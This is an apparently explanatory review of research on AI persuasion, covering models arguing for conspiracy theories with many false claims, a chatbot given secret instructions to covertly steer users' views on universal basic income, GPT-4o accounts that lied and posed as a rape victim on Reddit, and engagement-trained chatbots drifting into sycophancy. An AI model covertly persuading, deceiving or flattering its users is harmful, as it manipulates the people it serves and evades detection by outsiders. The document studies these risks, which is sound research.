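| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
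| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it lowered it, and its normal safeguards made little difference. People rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for a conspiracy theory. Arguing for the truth gave the model no advantage on average, presumably because people can't check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation.

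In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. This may be because true beliefs are easier to adopt wholeheartedly. But people started at 55 on average, so a typical person could fall by 55 points and rise by only 45, which could explain part of the gap.

The three newer models in the table had larger effects than GPT-4o, in some cases about twice as large. The comparison is rough because they were tested in a separate experiment with different participants, who also wrote social media posts before and after the conversation. If the difference is real, persuasion had not reached its limit with GPT-4o. For someone who starts at 55 on a 100-point scale, a rise of 23 points is about half of the possible increase, so the scale may soon be too short to measure larger effects.

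Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote belief in conspiracy theories by almost two thirds but hardly changed its ability to reduce that belief. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused or ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it argued for the theory, its effect was only 64 percent of the standard model's. This limit on persuasion comes from the supply of true facts rather than from the listener.

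The limit is only partial, because true statements can mislead. A model can mention a real government cover-up, leave out the evidence that this case is different, and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. Across the first three experiments, the conversations with the most accurate claims still increased belief. Making more false claims did not clearly make models more persuasive. Of the three newer models, Gemini made the highest share of false claims and was the least effective at promoting conspiracies, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

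A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21 percent of the conversations where it was instructed to, and usually argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. A developer can therefore prevent this use of a model, but the results for the other three models show that most had not.

The false beliefs were also easy to reverse, at least immediately. In the first experiment, after a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its original level. People were much less willing to spread what they had come to believe. When the models argued against a theory, the share who said they would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. Measuring only willingness to post would have made these models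 look poor at promoting conspiracy theories.

Costello and colleagues also found that people differed widely in how far their beliefs moved. Hearing the case for a theory rather than the case against it made an estimated difference of 17.5 points in final belief for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference.

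## Persuasion experiments: AI against expert humans

If skilled people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. In 2025 the evidence suggested it had caught up. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between models and people from 7 studies with 17,422 participants in total. The models' average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

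That average combined very different comparisons. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of the comparisons used a single written message. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the model and the subject, AI's performance relative to people was about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. This is weak evidence, because they estimated six numbers from 12 results and the same calculation ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4.

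One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), used money to motivate its human persuaders. They tried to steer quiz takers towards an answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a person. Claude's lead was about 10 points when it argued for a wrong answer and 3.5 points when it argued for a right one. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not reliably better than the human persuaders overall.

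### Five kinds of human persuader

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations throughout, newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and much stronger human opponents. They included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position before and after a typed conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers instructed the AI to use facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in 2025.

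The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI figure is the average for the first two experiments.

| Persuader | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | 13.9 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the elite debaters, after training against the AI | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 8.3 |
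| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Random laypeople | Ordinary members of an online research panel | 4.7 |

The experts researched their issues in advance and could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, so their long experience doesn't seem to have helped them much in this format. Relying more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts didn't help either. Persuaders said they had done this in 71 percent of the human conversations, and AI's lead over them in those conversations was 6 points.

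After the first experiment, the debaters got a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 in the second. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because only 43 of the 56 debaters took part in the second experiment, and they may have been more motivated than those who didn't.

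None of the 318 estimates of how far individual laypeople and debaters moved opinion exceeded the AI's effect. Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to identify an exceptional persuader reliably, so the spread between persuaders is more informative. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the effects of persuaders of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If debaters' abilities are normally distributed with that spread, the best of a million debaters should move opinion by about 11.7 points, which is less than the AI did.

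Persuasion by text can therefore exceed what the best humans achieve. But they were all typing, and the second experiment suggests that typing made them less persuasive.

### Slowing the AI down

The speed test mentioned earlier held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The delay was easy to impose, but the models didn't keep reliably to a word limit. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

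target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 57 halfway through, its next target would be (51 − 28.5) / 0.5 = 45 words. The final average was 55 words.

The AI did 4.2 points worse when it was slowed down, which left it tied with the coached debaters. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human to them.

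The tie suggests that AI's advantage comes from how much it can write, not from writing better sentences than a champion debater. But the test changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more. The AI also still had instructions to use facts, and a different approach might work better in 55 words.

### Do more claims cause more persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI is more persuasive than humans because it packs more information into a conversation. Slowing it down cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect in a linear fit (R² = 0.89). After adjusting for the number of claims, they detected no difference in persuasive effect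 between human and AI persuaders.

This close fit doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make a particular number of claims, and a persuader who makes many claims probably also knows more and explains better. The researchers assigned the speed limit at random, but it changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together. Averaging also hides the differences between individual listeners, so a fit across 13 averages looks much tighter than a fit across thousands of conversations would.

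Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2025 experiments, where they estimated that differences in the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. But the most persuasive combinations moved opinion by 15.9 points with about 22 claims, which is further than the 2026 models moved it with 37. The issues and participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the number of claims isn't all that matters.

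In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a model try to talk Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed, and varied what it was allowed to say. With its usual instructions, the model lowered belief by 10.9 points. When its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned argument, it lowered belief by only 3.8 points.

Another group talked to a model instructed to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. It used 588 words instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points, so brevity did not detectably make the model less persuasive.

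The brevity result is only weak evidence against the claims explanation. If the relationship from the 2026 experiments applied here, cutting the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7 would reduce effectiveness by about 1.5 points. The brief version was an estimated 2.7 points more effective than the normal one, but the 95 percent interval ran from 1.5 points less effective to 6.9 points more. The experiment shows that facts and arguments matter, but it was too small to settle whether their number does. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

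Liu and colleagues explained AI's lead differently. In their quiz, Claude succeeded partly because it used more words of total certainty, such as "completely". That can't explain the 2026 results, in which the AI used fewer such words than the humans did.

### Three ways that claims might work

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims would persuade people. These reasons have different implications for a ceiling on persuasion, but their data can't distinguish between them.

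If each claim adds a little persuasion of its own, the effect should keep growing, by less each time, as long as the listener can take in new claims.

A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. If so, a persuader who knew the listener well could do as well with only a few claims. The small benefit of personalization in the 2025 experiments counts against this explanation, unless the persuader couldn't tell from a questionnaire which argument would work.

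Finally, people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. Claims would then persuade even people who only skimmed them, and false claims would persuade about as well as true ones. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had similar associations with persuasion. People also failed to notice the difference, since the share of false claims had almost no relationship with their sense that their partner had made things up. But any such effect could disappear if people learned how easily an AI can produce a long list of facts.

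### Tripling the claims again

Hackenburg and colleagues do not extend their line beyond the data, but a rough extrapolation is possible. Increasing the number of claims from 12 to 37, a factor of about 3.1, came with a gain of about 4 points. If the log relationship continued, another 4 points would require increasing it by the same factor again, to about 114 claims. In the AI's usual style, that would be roughly three times as much text in the same 14 minutes.

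*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) reviews 190 studies and estimates an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. The table assumes six AI messages per conversation, the typical number.

| Version | Claims | Words | Reading time | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at human speed | 12 | 330 | 1.4 min | 9.7 |
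| Normal AI | 37 | 1,760 | 7.4 min | 13.9 |
| Three times the text | 114 | 5,400 | 23 min | 18.1 if the line holds |
| Same claims, written more tightly | 114 | 3,100 | 13 min | 18.1 if the line holds |

An average reader spends about half of the conversation reading, which leaves the other half to think and type. Even someone who read 300 words a minute and never replied couldn't finish three times as much text in 14 minutes.

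The AI could fit more claims into a conversation by writing more concisely. It made about one claim every 48 words at its normal length, but one every 28 words when it had to be brief. At that density, 114 claims would take 13 minutes to read, which leaves one minute of a 14-minute conversation for the reader's replies. So adding claims could probably raise the conversation's effect by a few more points at most.

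This is a limit of the channel, and a half-hour conversation would have room for the extra claims, but they would add little. On the log curve, one more claim adds about 0.3 points when the persuader has made 12, 0.1 points at 37 and 0.03 at 114. The 0.3 figure matches the 2025 experiments, which estimated a gain of 0.30 points per claim in conversations that mostly had far fewer than 37 claims. A persuader could also improve in ways unrelated to the number of claims, and the calculation doesn't estimate how much that could add.

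### Donations and petitions

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Each participant chatted with the AI or a canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

Compared with the control group, the AI raised 21.3 pence more per person and the canvassers 6.6 pence more. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give, by 6 percentage points, but most of its lead came from larger gifts. Donors gave about 13 pence more, on average, after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser.

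An earlier study gives reason to doubt that the AI's stock of facts also explains this result. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The second experiment compared eight sets of instructions for the model. Instructions to provide information about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Instructions that let the model combine all the approaches raised it the most, by 23.7 points. The effects on opinions and on signing were not detectably correlated across conditions, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, the experiments could have missed a modest correlation.

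The two effects also seem to involve different people, since opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition and the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A ceiling on changing minds therefore wouldn't necessarily apply to getting supporters to act. For donations, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve, a kind of information that had worked well for petitions.

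All of these actions took little money or effort. Nobody could give more than the £1 they had just received, and signing a petition takes a minute. We can't tell from these experiments whether an AI could get people to make a large donation or change their vote.

### What remains after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated their views again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation.

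| Persuader | Immediate effect (points) | Effect after 5 to 10 months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of AI's effect remained, while the human effect was no longer detectable. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than the control group.

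The 2025 experiments, in which 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month, used an older model and different issues, so the two sets of results may not follow the same pattern of decay. If they do, the decay must slow over time, because an effect that lost 60 percent of its remaining strength every month would fall from 12.9 points to about 0.1 after five months and almost zero after ten. Most of the change apparently fades within weeks, but a small part may last much longer.

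A campaign could try to make up for this decay by repeating the conversation. Nobody has tested whether the effects of several long conversations add up, but the quiz gives some reason to doubt that they would. Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about 1 point per question, from about 13 points on the first to about 4 on the tenth, while the humans' effectiveness did not change.

The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident of a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Persuasiveness may therefore decline much less with repetition if listeners never catch the persuader being wrong.

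### Speech, friends and other gaps

The format of these experiments probably favoured the AI. The debaters sent about 54 words every 95 seconds, or 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. The chat program also stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, according to Brysbaert, so speaking would let a debater deliver information at least four times as fast. A talking AI would have to slow down to be understood, since its usual 1,760 words would take about 11 minutes to say aloud. The AI's lead could be much smaller in speech, although the human would still need to have all the facts ready.

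A face and a voice may also help a human persuader build rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, but those studies tested political messages rather than in-person selling. The experiments comparing AI with expert humans also did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

Telling participants that they were talking to an AI might not have made them much harder to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, everyone knew this, and a warning that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect.

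Every persuader in these experiments was a stranger to the listener. People often take advice from a friend or a doctor because of years of experience with them, which a list of claims can't replace in 15 minutes. AI's lead over human strangers therefore doesn't show that it would beat someone the listener trusts.

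## Persuasion in ordinary chatbot use

People are more familiar with a chatbot they use every day than with the persuaders in those experiments, and it may have a lot of information about them, but it would have to persuade them while helping with tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets. The chatbot's owner could also change its instructions for millions of people at once. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That attempt was too obvious to stay hidden, but a subtler one might have gone unnoticed.

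Velez and colleagues tried a subtler one in the eight-week experiment mentioned near the start.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and invited about 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, participants did small paid tasks on the service, such as planning a trip, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

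The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot received a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI). The chatbot was to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, then add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. If a second model flagged an addition at the end of a reply as forced, the software deleted it. A control group of 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot. The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

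Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday subjects lead to it. The table shows how far participants moved towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95 percent intervals where the paper reports them. The last row counts people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes and everyone else as a no.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
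|---|---|---|
| Three-question index, standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same index, points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yes-or-no item, percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect on the index is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point change on the yes-or-no item could easily be chance. Seven weekly surveys during the study showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building.

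### Few openings

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news page and put suggested questions about money on the home screen. Exposure rose to 60 percent in the last three weeks. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

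Members of the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot raised UBI in 3.4 percent of them. It would have had even fewer chances to bring up most other political subjects. The last column below multiplies each subject's share of conversations on the service by 65.

| Subject | Share of conversations | Conversations per person in eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% | 2.9 |
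| Economic problems | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| The war in Iran | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| Immigration | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| Abortion | 0.04% | 0.03 |

These users were also paid to chat, earning $4 for every week with at least ten conversations. Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues suggest that politics is rare in unpaid use too. In the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about one in 10,000. Politics, policy and social issues, broadly defined, made up 5.75 percent. The people who bring up politics are probably also the most engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

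### Weak doses

The rough calculation near the start divided the effect by the 60 percent of people who saw any mention of UBI, and it showed that missed exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues used a stricter figure, the extra share of people who saw an argument for the assigned side. That share was 51 percent, because some mentions were hedged or did not take the assigned side.

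effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Missed exposure therefore explains a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion, and the weakness of what people received explains the remaining factor of five.

People in the covert group read very roughly 65 words of argument about UBI in two months. They had an average of 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and a typical conversation contained 54 words about UBI, compared with 212 in the open group. When the chatbot argued against UBI, it often conceded the policy's benefits first.

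The effect had probably also partly faded by the final survey. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about twice the overall figure. People chose when to chat, so this comparison isn't randomized, but it is consistent with the fading seen in other persuasion experiments.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether a larger dose of persuasion would have worked better. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet the effect was no larger in the top third. But if every such conversation had the same effect, the extra one would have added only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for this experiment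 to detect reliably.

### When people did discuss the subject

In a side experiment during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, so the subject was sure to come up. For a random half, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The biased version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on UBI. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer detectable.

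A hidden instruction can therefore change opinions once the conversation reaches the subject. But this instruction was also much more forceful than the one about UBI. The researchers told the model to make the favourable case throughout, leave out harms unless the user raised them, and steer web searches towards favourable studies. The larger effect could come from this more forceful instruction as well as from guaranteed exposure. The researchers also did not preregister this test, and they compared the biased chatbot with a balanced one, not with one that never discussed social media.

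### The risk of being noticed

A company could have its chatbot argue harder or raise politics more often, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained instruction made people slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The openly persuasive chatbot raised the same two suspicions by 1.28 and 1.55 standard deviations.

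Covert persuasion thus has a limit that open persuasion lacks, similar to the limit on a cuckoo chick's begging. It is unclear how strict this limit is, because people in the covert group said they were less keen to continue but sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the service just as much. A company might accept some dissatisfaction if its users would find it inconvenient to leave.

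### Optimized to blend in

The experiment is good evidence that a modest change to a chatbot's instructions has little effect on opinion over eight weeks, but weak evidence of a ceiling, because nobody optimized the covert messages to persuade. Velez and colleagues refined the instruction with an automated method that scored each version on how often and how naturally the chatbot raised UBI, and on whether it did so equally for both sides. A company could instead use a reward model to select the most persuasive sentences, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025.

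Other features of the design also reduced the effect. The default model, DeepSeek V3.2, was the less persuasive of the two available. In an earlier test with open conversations about UBI, it moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5. Only 28 percent of participants ever switched to Claude during the eight weeks. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. And they had used the service for only a month before the persuasion began, whereas some people will use one chatbot for years.

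Other features of the study made persuasion easier. Payment and the added news stories created opportunities to persuade that ordinary use would not, and opinions on UBI were easy to change. Opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate would presumably have changed less. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small.

### What campaigns achieve without AI

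Small effects are normal in political persuasion. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 field experiments on real campaigns' letters, phone calls, visits and advertising, and adds nine new ones on door-to-door canvassing. Its best estimate of the average effect on whom Americans vote for in a general election is zero. The usual explanation, that rival campaigns cancel each other out, can't account for this result because an opponent can't aim its reply only at the people assigned to the treatment group.

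Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters have already heard whatever they care to remember, and that most of them vote by party label. Campaigns did change minds in primaries and ballot measures, where there is no party label to follow. They could also change minds many months before a general election, but those gains disappeared before the vote. UBI, which has no clear party label, is closer to a ballot measure.

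Averages can again hide a minority of people who respond. Working America, the canvassing organization that took part in the nine new experiments, ran trials early in the campaign to learn which voters responded. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, using those results to choose whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The method worked only in some elections, and it was expensive.

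An average effect of zero means that one more leaflet or visit adds nothing, on average, after months of news and advertising. That effect is the slope of the response curve after heavy exposure, not its height, so a zero doesn't mean that voters can't be persuaded.

Lack of attention is only part of the reason. In 59 experiments, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020, *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*) showed people advertisements from the 2016 presidential race. More than 90 percent of those assigned to watch one later reported seeing a campaign advertisement, yet the average advertisement raised a candidate's favourability by only 0.056 scale points, about as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions on UBI. The effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. These figures come from *Errata On Coppock, Hill and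 Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects several numbers in the paper but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

In three of four tests, the effects also varied no more than chance would produce. If campaign advertisements are all about equally weak, choosing the best of many gains very little. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) likewise found that more than 1.1 million advertisement views in a real election hardly changed the vote in the targeted precincts.

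Conversation with an AI seems to persuade people more than advertising does, even about political candidates. In experiments that Lin and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, people talked to a chatbot that supported a leading candidate during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Simon (2026) recounts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, mainly through relevant facts and evidence. But the researchers had again arranged the conversations.

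Simon thinks that getting someone's attention is hard and that persuading them afterwards is comparatively easy. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The same budget would persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many people with a language model. That saving is useful for a campaign, but small given that the model makes the conversation itself almost free.

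### The missing effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the stronger claim that the effects found in studies have not appeared outside them at all. Tadepalli reasons that if anyone can rent a superhuman persuader, campaigns and intelligence agencies should be using it with visible results. Tadepalli looked for those results in direct political messaging and left out other routes, such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

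Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost badly. A late swing produced by AI should have helped them beat their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

This part of the argument is weak. It relies on AI-generated advertisements, but the large effects in studies come from conversations. A four-point polling error would hide an average effect of less than a point, and the last polls would already reflect any earlier change. Republicans might also have lost by slightly more without the advertisements.

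Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more informative because they directly measure the bottleneck, which is getting people to engage. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, 1.7 percent of the people targeted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. The conversations might have been very persuasive, but only 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted had one that long.

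Foreign propaganda has done no better, at least in the cases that became public. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli concludes that experiments test persuasion under unusually easy conditions, with volunteers who have agreed to pay attention and may not care much about the subject. Linch (2026) reaches a similar view more tentatively in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organization Forethought. Linch counts relationship-building, deception and mass appeal as part of persuasion, and on that definition places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. But Linch thinks an AI's persuasiveness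 is much harder to assess than its ability at mathematics or hacking.

### Would anyone notice?

It may be too early to tell. Hackenburg and colleagues' results against champion debaters came out in June 2026, less than five months before the midterms, and only a few campaigns tried conversational chatbots. Campaigns that learn which voters reply could improve their methods by the next election, but better arguments won't help much with the 98 percent who never answer the first text.

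Detection is a more serious problem. Velez and colleagues had a randomized control group and followed 2,566 people to the end, but could not distinguish a 1-point change on the yes-or-no item from zero. They would have needed about 37,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of that size, and a real election has no control group. Effects on a targeted minority are even easier to miss because averages can hide them. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes this criticism of research on digital campaigns, which mostly reports averages.

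The known cases are also a biased sample, since competent covert persuasion would leave little public trace. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers at Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98 percent of the forum's real users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. They had a ready audience, because the forum's members were asking for counterarguments. The researchers meant to publish their results, whereas a political operative doing the same thing would have kept quiet.

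People could use this reply to defend any claim about hidden influence, which is an obvious weakness. A lack of visible effects is at least some evidence against large ones. If covert AI campaigns were moving opinion by 20 points, pollsters would see the shift even without knowing the cause.

Chatbots could also influence users through the sources they consult. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses The Washington Post's tests of the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the midterms. ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of its answers to election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent. The site's owner doesn't have to control a chatbot or find a natural opening for the subject, because users raise it themselves. Citations don't show that anyone changed their vote, and few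 conversations concern elections. Still, Velez and colleagues say that biased sources could have larger effects than the method they used.

They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders could look for it by asking the same questions repeatedly and seeing whether the answers change. That would catch a company that altered its chatbot's answers for everyone. It would probably miss an instruction like the one in the experiment, which depended on what each user already believed, unless the outsiders used accounts that expressed political views.

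## Chatbots trained to please or keep their users

A company can also influence its users without giving its chatbot secret instructions. If it trains the chatbot on what users approve of, or on how long they keep talking, the chatbot may learn to manipulate them even though nobody at the company intended it.

The persuasion experiments rewarded models for changing someone's opinion on a chosen issue, which is hard to do without decent arguments. A thumbs-up is easier to get. For example, someone who writes that a colleague is plotting against them will probably approve of a reply that agrees, even if it gives no evidence. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter people and tell them what they want to hear.

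Training strengthens whatever raises the chatbot's score. Suppose the score is user approval, and 70 percent of users approve when the chatbot honestly criticizes their business plan, while 80 percent approve when it praises the plan. Writing equally popular criticism takes tact and knowledge that the model may not have, but it can already write praise. Training will therefore make praise more common, even if the developers never wanted flattery. Rewarding a chatbot when users come back has a similar weakness, because people may return to a chatbot that is useful, entertaining or just hard to leave.

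### Chai's tests of engagement

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), by the company's researchers, describes training reward models on users' behaviour. The simplest version counted a reply as good if the user kept talking after it. The app then generated four candidate replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n selection. A comparison group used the same chatbot without selection.

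A reward model trained on 24 million examples made conversations about 50 percent longer. Each tenfold increase in the number of examples added 11.4 percentage points, with no sign of levelling off. About 14 points of the total gain came instead from giving the reward model more of each conversation as input.

Compared with choosing from 4 candidates, choosing from 8 lengthened conversations by another 6.9 percent, and choosing from 16 by 13.6 percent. Each doubling added about the same amount, which is close to what the theory of searching for the best message predicts over this small range. But the company stayed with 4 candidates. Each doubling also doubled the computation needed, and every extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3 percent.

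Star ratings were less useful as a reward. Users had given the top mark to 84 percent of the replies they rated, which left little room to improve on that scale. A reward model trained to predict top marks lengthened conversations by only 1.2 percent, which could be chance. Training it to predict three stars or more, which mostly meant avoiding bad replies, lengthened conversations by 9.8 percent.

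In a separate test, Irvine and colleagues followed new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes compared with having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first reward model lengthened conversations the most but had the smallest effect on retention, so a company that measured only conversation length would have picked it. If one measure of engagement levels off, that doesn't mean the others have stopped rising.

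These gains are percentages, not percentage points. Chai's chatbot was a small model with 6 billion parameters, and it was probably much easier to improve than a current one. The paper still has placeholders where some numbers should be, which is a reason for some caution about its finer details.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other training changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

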